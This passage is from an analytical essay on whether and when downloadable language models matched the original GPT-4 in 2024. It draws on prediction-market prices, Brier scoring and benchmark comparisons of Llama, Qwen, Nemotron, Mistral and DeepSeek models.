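Manifold's prices stayed below certainty for longer. *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating* stood at 94% in September 2024. A January 2025 copy of Manifold's market on when an open-source model would outperform GPT-4 still showed only 88% for the second half of 2024, with 2% for the first half and 5% for 2025, although one trader had commented that several open models were already better than the original GPT-4. The models released in 2024 were known by then, so the remaining doubt must have been about which GPT-4 counted and how the market would resolve, unless its seven traders were too few to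 correct the price.

Prices like these combine the chance that an event happens with the chance that the resolver recognises it. The Manifold market on GPT-4-1106 listed a number of required benchmarks that the creator never filled in, so even a trader with perfect knowledge of future models would not have known what to bet.

### The Brier score

For a single question, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, the formula is

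Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The worked forecast of 69% scores (0.69 − 1)² = 0.096. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 69% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 86% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the real chance of Yes is 69%, a forecaster who says 69% can expect an average score of 0.21. One who exaggerates to 99% can expect 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%, because each No scores 0.98.

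The score also depends on when the forecaster answers. A 99% forecast entered on release day scores much better than a 69% forecast from September 2023, but it requires no skill. A fair comparison uses forecasts made on the same date or averages them over the life of the question. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023), for example, lists a "spot scoring time" two days after the question opened, so Metaculus can score forecasts as they stood then.

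### A longer forecast without a number

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much broader prediction in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected open-source models to fade as leading American companies kept their best methods secret, which would give the United States a lasting advantage. Llama 3.1 405B came out seven weeks later, but one strong open model could not refute a claim about the years ahead.

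In a June 2026 scorecard of eight of his major predictions, this was the only one graded "Wrong". The grader's main reason was that leading open models, such as DeepSeek V4, were only three to six months behind the best closed ones and far cheaper.

A reader objected that open models were still well behind and that investors were evidently willing to bet on closed companies keeping an advantage. The grader had anticipated a related defence, that Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which they had. He conceded that closed developers could hold a durable lead even if open models didn't fade, but he kept the grade. He had judged the claim as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024, and he argued that Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on that reading. Keeping the best methods secret does little to keep the technology from a rival who can download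 a nearly equal model months later.

The grade is fair for the word "fade", but closed developers could still have a lasting advantage. A lead of a few months can bring a great deal of money, and perhaps of military power, if they renew it every time open models catch up. The grader said he would move the verdict back to "Open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

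Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Aschenbrenner's claim, because he gave no probability and set no test. A scorable version might have been: "On 1 June 2026, the best downloadable model will be more than 12 months behind the best closed model on a named index." Someone who put 80% on that and was wrong would have scored 0.64. The Metaculus question was narrower and less interesting, but it produced a probability that people could check.

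### Skill and luck

A single Yes was compatible with forecasts of 43%, 69% and 86%, so it can shift the odds between them but can't show that 69% was right. Suppose two forecasters used the same method with medians of 14 and 24 months, which gave probabilities of 86% and 43%. The Yes was twice as likely under the first forecast, so an onlooker who had considered the forecasters equally credible should now give the first about a 67% chance of having had the better model. The exact date favours the shorter median by less, about 1.5 to 1, because Llama 3.1 405B arrived after 16.3 months, between the two medians.

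Metaculus forecasters gave a 43% chance that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-4's API by at least two thirds before 2024, and OpenAI did so in November 2023. Their forecast scores 0.32, worse than a 50% forecast would have. They may still have judged the evidence well, because events with a 43% chance happen often.

Telling skill from luck takes many questions. If a forecaster gives 69%, the correct probability, on each of a long series of independent questions, the expected advantage over always saying 50% is only 0.036 per question, while the score on any one question is either 0.10 or 0.48. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, after about 95 questions.

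The questions also have to be independent, and the ones about open models were not. Llama 3.1 405B alone probably settled the Metaculus question and provided the scores that settled Manifold's market on whether Meta would outperform GPT-4. Someone who bet Yes on both was right about one event, so the two bets count as little more than one success.

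## Checking the candidate models of 2023 and 2024

About ten downloadable models came close enough to the original GPT-4 before 2025 to need a careful check. Most of them come in two versions, a base model and one trained further for conversation. OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4 come from its base model, so whether a candidate passes can depend on which version the resolver compares with those scores.

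### Four models that fell far short

Meta released Llama 2 70B two months before the Metaculus question opened. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), which tested many models under the same settings, reports that Llama 2 70B scored 56.4% on GSM8K, compared with 92.1% for the original GPT-4.

MMLU scores alone exclude the other three. Falcon 180B, from September 2023, scored about 70%, the same as GPT-3.5. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, scored about 71%. Grok-1, whose weights Elon Musk's company xAI published in March 2024, scored 73%. All three got roughly twice as many questions wrong as GPT-4, and no reasonable change to the prompt would close a gap of 13 points or more.

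### Command R+ and Llama 3 70B

The Canadian company Cohere released Command R+ on 4 April 2024. It has 104 billion weights and a non-commercial licence (Willison, 2024, *llm-command-r*). Five days later it ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, higher than any other open-weight model and "beating one of the GPT-4s" (Willison, 2024, *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*). Ruder (2024), who works at Cohere, also claimed in *Command R+* that the model beat "some versions of GPT-4". The podcast ThursdAI (2024) called this a milestone, because earlier open-weight models had beaten GPT-4 only on narrow tasks such as coding or medicine.

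A model could beat "one of the GPT-4s" without matching the original, since the June 2023 version rated well below it. Lunary, a software company, lists ratings of 1189 for Command R+ and 1186 for the original. By the Elo formula, a three-point lead means winning 50.4% of votes, and it would take about 50,000 direct votes to distinguish that from an even split. Command R+ had therefore only matched the original in visitors' votes. Lunary also lists an MMLU score of 76% for Command R+, ten points below GPT-4.

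Llama 3 70B, which Meta released on 18 April, did much better with voters. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that it rose to the top of the English-language ranking after more than 50,000 battles, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In March, GPT-4 Turbo had rated more than 60 points above the original GPT-4, so English-speaking voters probably preferred Llama 3 70B to the original GPT-4 by a clear margin. The result surprised LMSYS, which investigated whether it held for harder prompts and whether duplicate prompts had influenced it.

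Llama 3 70B was much weaker on exams. The table compares it and five other base models with the original GPT-4. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Base model | Released | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 79.5% | 48.2% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 84.2% | 64.6% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
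| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 81.1% | 57.3% | – | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 85.2% | 61.0% | 89.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 86.1% | 59.1% | 91.5% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 87.1% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The figures for Llama 3 70B and the two Qwen models come from Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), those for Nemotron and Llama 3.1 from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and those for DeepSeek-V3 from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GPT-4's BBH score comes from *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a family of Chinese models, and may be for the finished version of GPT-4. Differences of a point or two on GSM8K mean little because developers used different numbers of solved examples.

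Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, was level with the original GPT-4 on GPQA, a hard test of graduate-level science questions. It scored 36.3%, and *ChatGLM* lists 35.7% for GPT-4. But it trailed by 7 points on MMLU, 14 on GSM8K and 19 on HumanEval. It was also weaker overall on an independent measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives it 121 on that index, where the original GPT-4 has 126.

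### Qwen2-72B and Nemotron-4 340B

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B attracted less attention than Llama 3 70B but came closer to GPT-4. Its deficits on HumanEval and BBH were too small to be meaningful. It also nearly tied with gpt-4-0314 on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge. It scored 48.1, where 50 is a tie and the standard error is about 2.2. It trailed GPT-4 by 2.2 points on MMLU and 3 on GSM8K. Few users would notice gaps that small, but the MMLU gap is about five standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it.

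Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, also from June, has almost five times as many weights as Qwen2-72B. Its finished version scored 73.2% on HumanEval and 92.3% on GSM8K, both above GPT-4's published figures, but its 82.6% on MMLU was below GPT-4's. One trader who bought Yes in Manifold's AlpacaEval market argued that Nemotron was enough to resolve it Yes if the question meant the original GPT-4.

Nemotron also came close to settling Manifold's market on when an open-source model would outperform GPT-4. That market required a model to match or beat GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks not specialised in mathematics or coding. The Nemotron base model beat GPT-4 on BBH and on WinoGrande, a common-sense test (89.5% to 87.5%), but trailed it on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions (94.3% to 96.3%). One more win on a general test would have been enough, although the WinoGrande lead was within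 the margin of error.

A resolver should not have relied on model judges alone. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, Google's Gemma 2 27B, also from June 2024, scored 57.5, clearly beating the original GPT-4. But its base model scored only 75.2% on MMLU, so it lacked a good deal of knowledge that GPT-4 had.

### Whether the question could have resolved before July

The answer depends on the rule. Under a rule based only on Arena votes, Llama 3 70B would have justified a Yes by early May, and a lenient resolver could have accepted Command R+ in April. Under a rule based on the Epoch Capabilities Index that allowed near ties, DeepSeek-V2 would have qualified in May because it was only a point behind GPT-4. But in DeepSeek's own later test, the DeepSeek-V2 base model scored 78.4% on MMLU and 43.3% on HumanEval, both well below GPT-4's scores.

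No model released before July would have met a rule that required a match on knowledge, programming and a third test. Qwen2-72B came closest, so a resolver who allowed a three-point margin on each test, perhaps because the question was about misuse, could reasonably have said Yes in June.

Metaculus waited to resolve the question, which was appropriate because the title uses "at least as capable" without naming a test. Resolving it Yes earlier would not have changed the result, since the deadline was 1 January 2025. If the deadline had been 30 June 2024, it would have changed the result, and forecasters would have been largely predicting whether votes or exam scores counted.

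### Llama 3.1 405B against the original GPT-4

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Meta trained it with almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, and chose a dense design over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. The model can handle up to 128,000 tokens of text.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the model as comparable in quality to GPT-4, but its comparisons use different versions of GPT-4. Meta compared its base model with OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4, and its finished model mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4-0125, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

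Llama 3.1 405B narrowly lost to the base model of the original GPT-4. It scored lower on MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K and WinoGrande (82.2% to 87.5%) and was level on ARC. It scored higher on BBH and on DROP (84.8% to 80.9%), a test of reading and simple arithmetic. The HumanEval gap could be due to chance, but the MMLU gap of 1.2 points is nearly three standard errors.

A difference in training data probably doesn't explain the gap on GSM8K. OpenAI included some of that test's practice questions in GPT-4's training data, while Meta kept such material out of the last stage of its own training. But when Meta experimented with adding the practice questions for GSM8K and MATH, they raised its 8-billion-weight model's GSM8K score by 24 points and made almost no difference to the 405B model.

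The finished model did much better:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4-0125 | GPT-4o | Original GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 87.3% | 85.1% | 89.1% | 86.4% (base) |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 64.8% | 74.0% | – |
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 67.0% (base) |
| GSM8K | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| MATH | 73.8% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 52.9% |
| GPQA | 51.1% | 41.4% | 53.6% | 35.7% |

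GSM8K is the fairest comparison in this table. *GPT-Fathom* tested the finished gpt-4-0314 with eight solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, and Meta tested its finished model in the same way. Meta's model scored 4.7 points higher, a gap of about five standard errors. Meta estimated that overlap between the test and its training data had raised its base model's score by 1.3 points. Subtracting that from the finished model's score would still leave it well ahead.

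MATH scores can vary widely when the settings differ. *ChatGLM* gives the original GPT-4 52.9%, while *GPT-Fathom* measured 38.6%. Llama 3.1 405B beats both figures, so the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict here, but it could easily decide a closer case.

Both models were given five examples on MMLU, and Llama scored 0.9 points higher. The GPT-4 score is for the base model, which probably matters little on a multiple-choice exam. Contamination is harder to rule out. Meta searched the benchmarks for eight-token sequences that also occurred in its training data, and found so many in MMLU and HumanEval that it couldn't estimate their effect.

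Llama's 22-point lead on HumanEval exaggerates the difference because it compares a finished model with a base model. Llama and GPT-4-0125 were within each other's margins of error, and Mentat's developers had found the first GPT-4 Turbo about equal to the original GPT-4 at programming. These comparisons are better evidence, and they mean Llama was probably at least as good at programming as the original.

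### What human judges preferred

Meta also paid people to compare answers. It collected about 7,000 prompts covering reasoning, coding, English and three other languages. About 60% were hard, and some were conversations of several turns. The teams that trained the model couldn't see the prompts. Annotators rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when they rated one answer "better" or "much better" than the other.

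Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as GPT-4-0125. It did better on reasoning and coding in longer conversations and worse on prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Its results against GPT-4o were mixed.

None of these comparisons included the original GPT-4, but the Arena ratings allow an indirect comparison. In March 2024, GPT-4-0125 was rated 63 points above the original, which corresponds to winning 59% of votes. A model that matches GPT-4-0125 should therefore beat the original more often than not, provided that Meta's annotators and Arena's visitors have similar preferences.

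### Independent results

Nearly all the evidence available on release day came from Meta. The independent results that followed supported Metaculus's Yes.

About a week after its release, Llama 3.1 405B ranked third overall on Arena and tied with GPT-4o in English, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o*. Arena gives tied models the same rank, and four models were tied with Llama or ahead of it. One of them, the small GPT-4o mini, shared first place. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points out that nobody would expect it near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. Llama's third place is therefore good evidence that people liked its answers, but weaker evidence that it could solve the hardest problems.

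Arena-Hard compares models directly with gpt-4-0314. Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.3, about nine standard errors above a tie. Alibaba and DeepSeek both give this figure in their reports. One may have copied it from the other or from a public table, so it should count as one result, but neither company had a reason to inflate a rival's score. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and the original GPT-4 scored 126.

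Overall, the evidence supports a Yes if the standard is the original GPT-4. The candidate's finished model won the only comparison with matching settings, scored slightly higher on MMLU, and clearly beat gpt-4-0314 when a model judged the answers. Its base model narrowly lost to GPT-4's, which is a real objection. But the Metaculus title is about a model's capability, and the GPT-4 that people knew was the finished model.

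### Whether it also matched GPT-4o

By Meta's figures, Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o on nine of 16 benchmarks and lost on seven, mostly by small margins. Epoch AI gives both models a score of 128. In LMArena's Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions, Llama 3.1 405B was rated 984 and GPT-4o 986.

DeepSeek's tests from December 2024 are much less favourable to Llama. GPT-4o beat it on six of seven programming measures. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in existing software, GPT-4o solved 38.8% and Llama solved 24.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o scored 38.2% and Llama scored 17.1%. DeepSeek was promoting its own model, but it had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's model over Meta's.

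Llama 3.1 405B therefore matched GPT-4o in conversation and on common exams, but not on harder programming or factual recall. If the question had named GPT-4o, its writer would have needed to specify which of these areas mattered.

### The market that depended on HellaSwag

Manifold's market on whether Meta would outperform GPT-4 resolved Yes after its creator dropped HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Dropping the test may have changed the result.

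The original rule required a model to beat GPT-4's average on HellaSwag (95.3%), MMLU (86.4%) and ARC (96.3%). The creator credited Llama 3.1 405B with 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC, so it needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag to pass. Meta didn't publish a HellaSwag score, but DeepSeek measured 89.2% for the base model. With that figure, its average is 91.6%, below GPT-4's 92.7%, so the market resolves No.

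HellaSwag was reasonable to distrust because Meta found that 85% of its questions overlapped with the training data and estimated that this had raised the score by about 14 points. But contamination normally raises a model's score, so dropping the test removed a comparison that Llama would probably have lost even with that help. Llama's finished version might have scored higher than the base model, so the reversal isn't certain.

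The creator also used thresholds meant for scores with solved examples to judge scores obtained without them. This didn't change the result on MMLU, because Llama's five-example score of 87.3% also passes the threshold.

### Mistral Large 2 and the Qwen2.5 models

Mistral released Mistral Large 2 on 24 July, one day after Llama 3.1 405B. Its main contribution was its smaller size of 123 billion weights, less than a third of Llama's. Mistral reported 84.0% on MMLU for the base model, 2.4 points below the original GPT-4, and 92% on HumanEval for the finished model. The licence limits it to research. If Meta had not released Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 alone would have left the question open to argument.

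Qwen2.5-72B would have settled the question. Alibaba released it in September 2024, after training it on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. Its base version was the first downloadable base model to match that of the original GPT-4. It scored within a point of GPT-4 on MMLU and GSM8K and higher on BBH, and its deficit on HumanEval was small enough to be chance. The instruction-tuned version scored 81.2 on Arena-Hard, well above Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a fifth of the weights.

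Some of these figures come only from Alibaba, but DeepSeek later tested several of these base models with the same prompts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.0% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.4%. Both scores are about a point below the developers' own, which suggests that DeepSeek's setup was slightly harsher and that Alibaba had not inflated its result.

Alibaba's coding scores need more caution. LiveCodeBench labels programming problems by release date. On problems from May 2023 to September 2024, Alibaba reported 55.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and 41.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used problems from August to November 2024, nearly all of them newer than Llama and many newer than Qwen2.5. On those, Qwen2.5-72B scored 31.1% and Llama 28.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B scored 28.7% and Llama 30.1%. Harder problems would explain the lower scores, but not readily why Qwen2.5 lost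 most or all of its 14-point lead. Qwen2.5 may have trained on some of the older problems or close copies of them, although differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

Alibaba released smaller versions on the same day, including a 32-billion-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no limits on use. Its base version scored 92.9% on GSM8K, 84.5% on BBH and 83.3% on MMLU, the last 3.1 points below the original GPT-4. But the finished version scored 74.5 on Arena-Hard, and the model could run on a gaming graphics card.

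Epoch AI's general estimate put the limit for a 24 GB card at 27 billion weights, but Qwen2.5-32B needs an unusually small cache. The model has 64 layers, each of which stores eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for each token is

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = about 262,000 bytes

A text of 8,000 tokens therefore needs 2.1 GB. Adding 17.3 GB for the weights at roughly 4 bits and about 2 GB for other software gives about 21.4 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090. Alibaba supplied quantized copies of its finished models, so users did not have to make their own. However, the published scores are probably for the full version, and the 4-bit copy may be a little further behind GPT-4.

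### Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3

On 6 December Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Willison ran on his laptop. Qwen2.5-72B was already small enough for such a machine, so Llama 3.3 mainly added a second company's model of that size and a well-documented test on a home computer. Meta had released Llama 3.1 70B earlier, on the same day as the 405B model. Its finished version scored 95.1% on GSM8K and 55.7 on Arena-Hard, but its MMLU score of 83.6% was 2.8 points too low.

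DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December, five days before the deadline, and removed most of the remaining doubt about quality. Its base model beat the original GPT-4 on MMLU and BBH, roughly tied on HumanEval and was 2.7 points behind on GSM8K. The finished version scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard and beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 tests in DeepSeek's table, including GPQA Diamond (59.1% to 49.9%) and SWE-bench Verified (42.0% to 38.8%). It lost only on SimpleQA and a test of answering questions from long texts.

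DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but other evidence supports the results. Willison quotes an independent score of 48% for DeepSeek-V3 on Aider Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages. DeepSeek reported 49.6% for the model and 16% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's index also puts DeepSeek-V3 above GPT-4o.

It was also cheap to train. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. The model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Part of its strength in mathematics and programming came from training on answers from an early version of DeepSeek's R1. When DeepSeek tried this on an older model, that model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%.

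### The verdicts

By the deadline, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had each released at least one model that matched the original GPT-4. The Yes answer therefore didn't depend on any one company or on a generous reading of Llama 3.1 405B's scores.

In the table, "narrow miss" means a shortfall of about two to four points on MMLU with competitive results elsewhere. A consumer machine is a desktop with one 24 GB graphics card or a laptop with 64 GB of shared memory. The consumer machine column shows only whether a 4-bit copy of the model fits. An asterisk marks a verdict based only on the developer's own scores.

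| Model (2024 release) | Original GPT-4 matched | GPT-4o matched | Anyone can download | Licence free of use limits | Runs on a consumer machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (4 April) | In votes only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B (18 April) | In votes only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen2-72B (June) | Narrow miss* | No* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B (June) | Narrow miss | No | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
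| Llama 3.1 405B (23 July) | Yes | On some tests | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B (23 July) | Narrow miss | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 (24 July) | Narrow miss* | No* | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B (19 September) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B (19 September) | Narrow miss* | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B (6 December) | Yes | Unclear* | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 December) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

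The licence made more difference to the date than any other condition. No model that clearly matched the original GPT-4 had a licence without use limits until DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, 20 days after the deadline. A resolver who accepted Qwen2.5-32B despite its narrow miss would date the first such release four months earlier.

| Conditions, in addition to public download | First met | Model |
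|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 matched | 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Original GPT-4 matched; consumer machine | 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Original GPT-4 matched; licence free of use limits | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Original GPT-4 matched; consumer machine; licence free of use limits | Not in 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B came closest |
| GPT-4o matched | 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
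| GPT-4o matched; consumer machine | Not clearly in 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B came closest |
| GPT-4o matched; licence free of use limits | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| All five tests | Not in 2024 | – |
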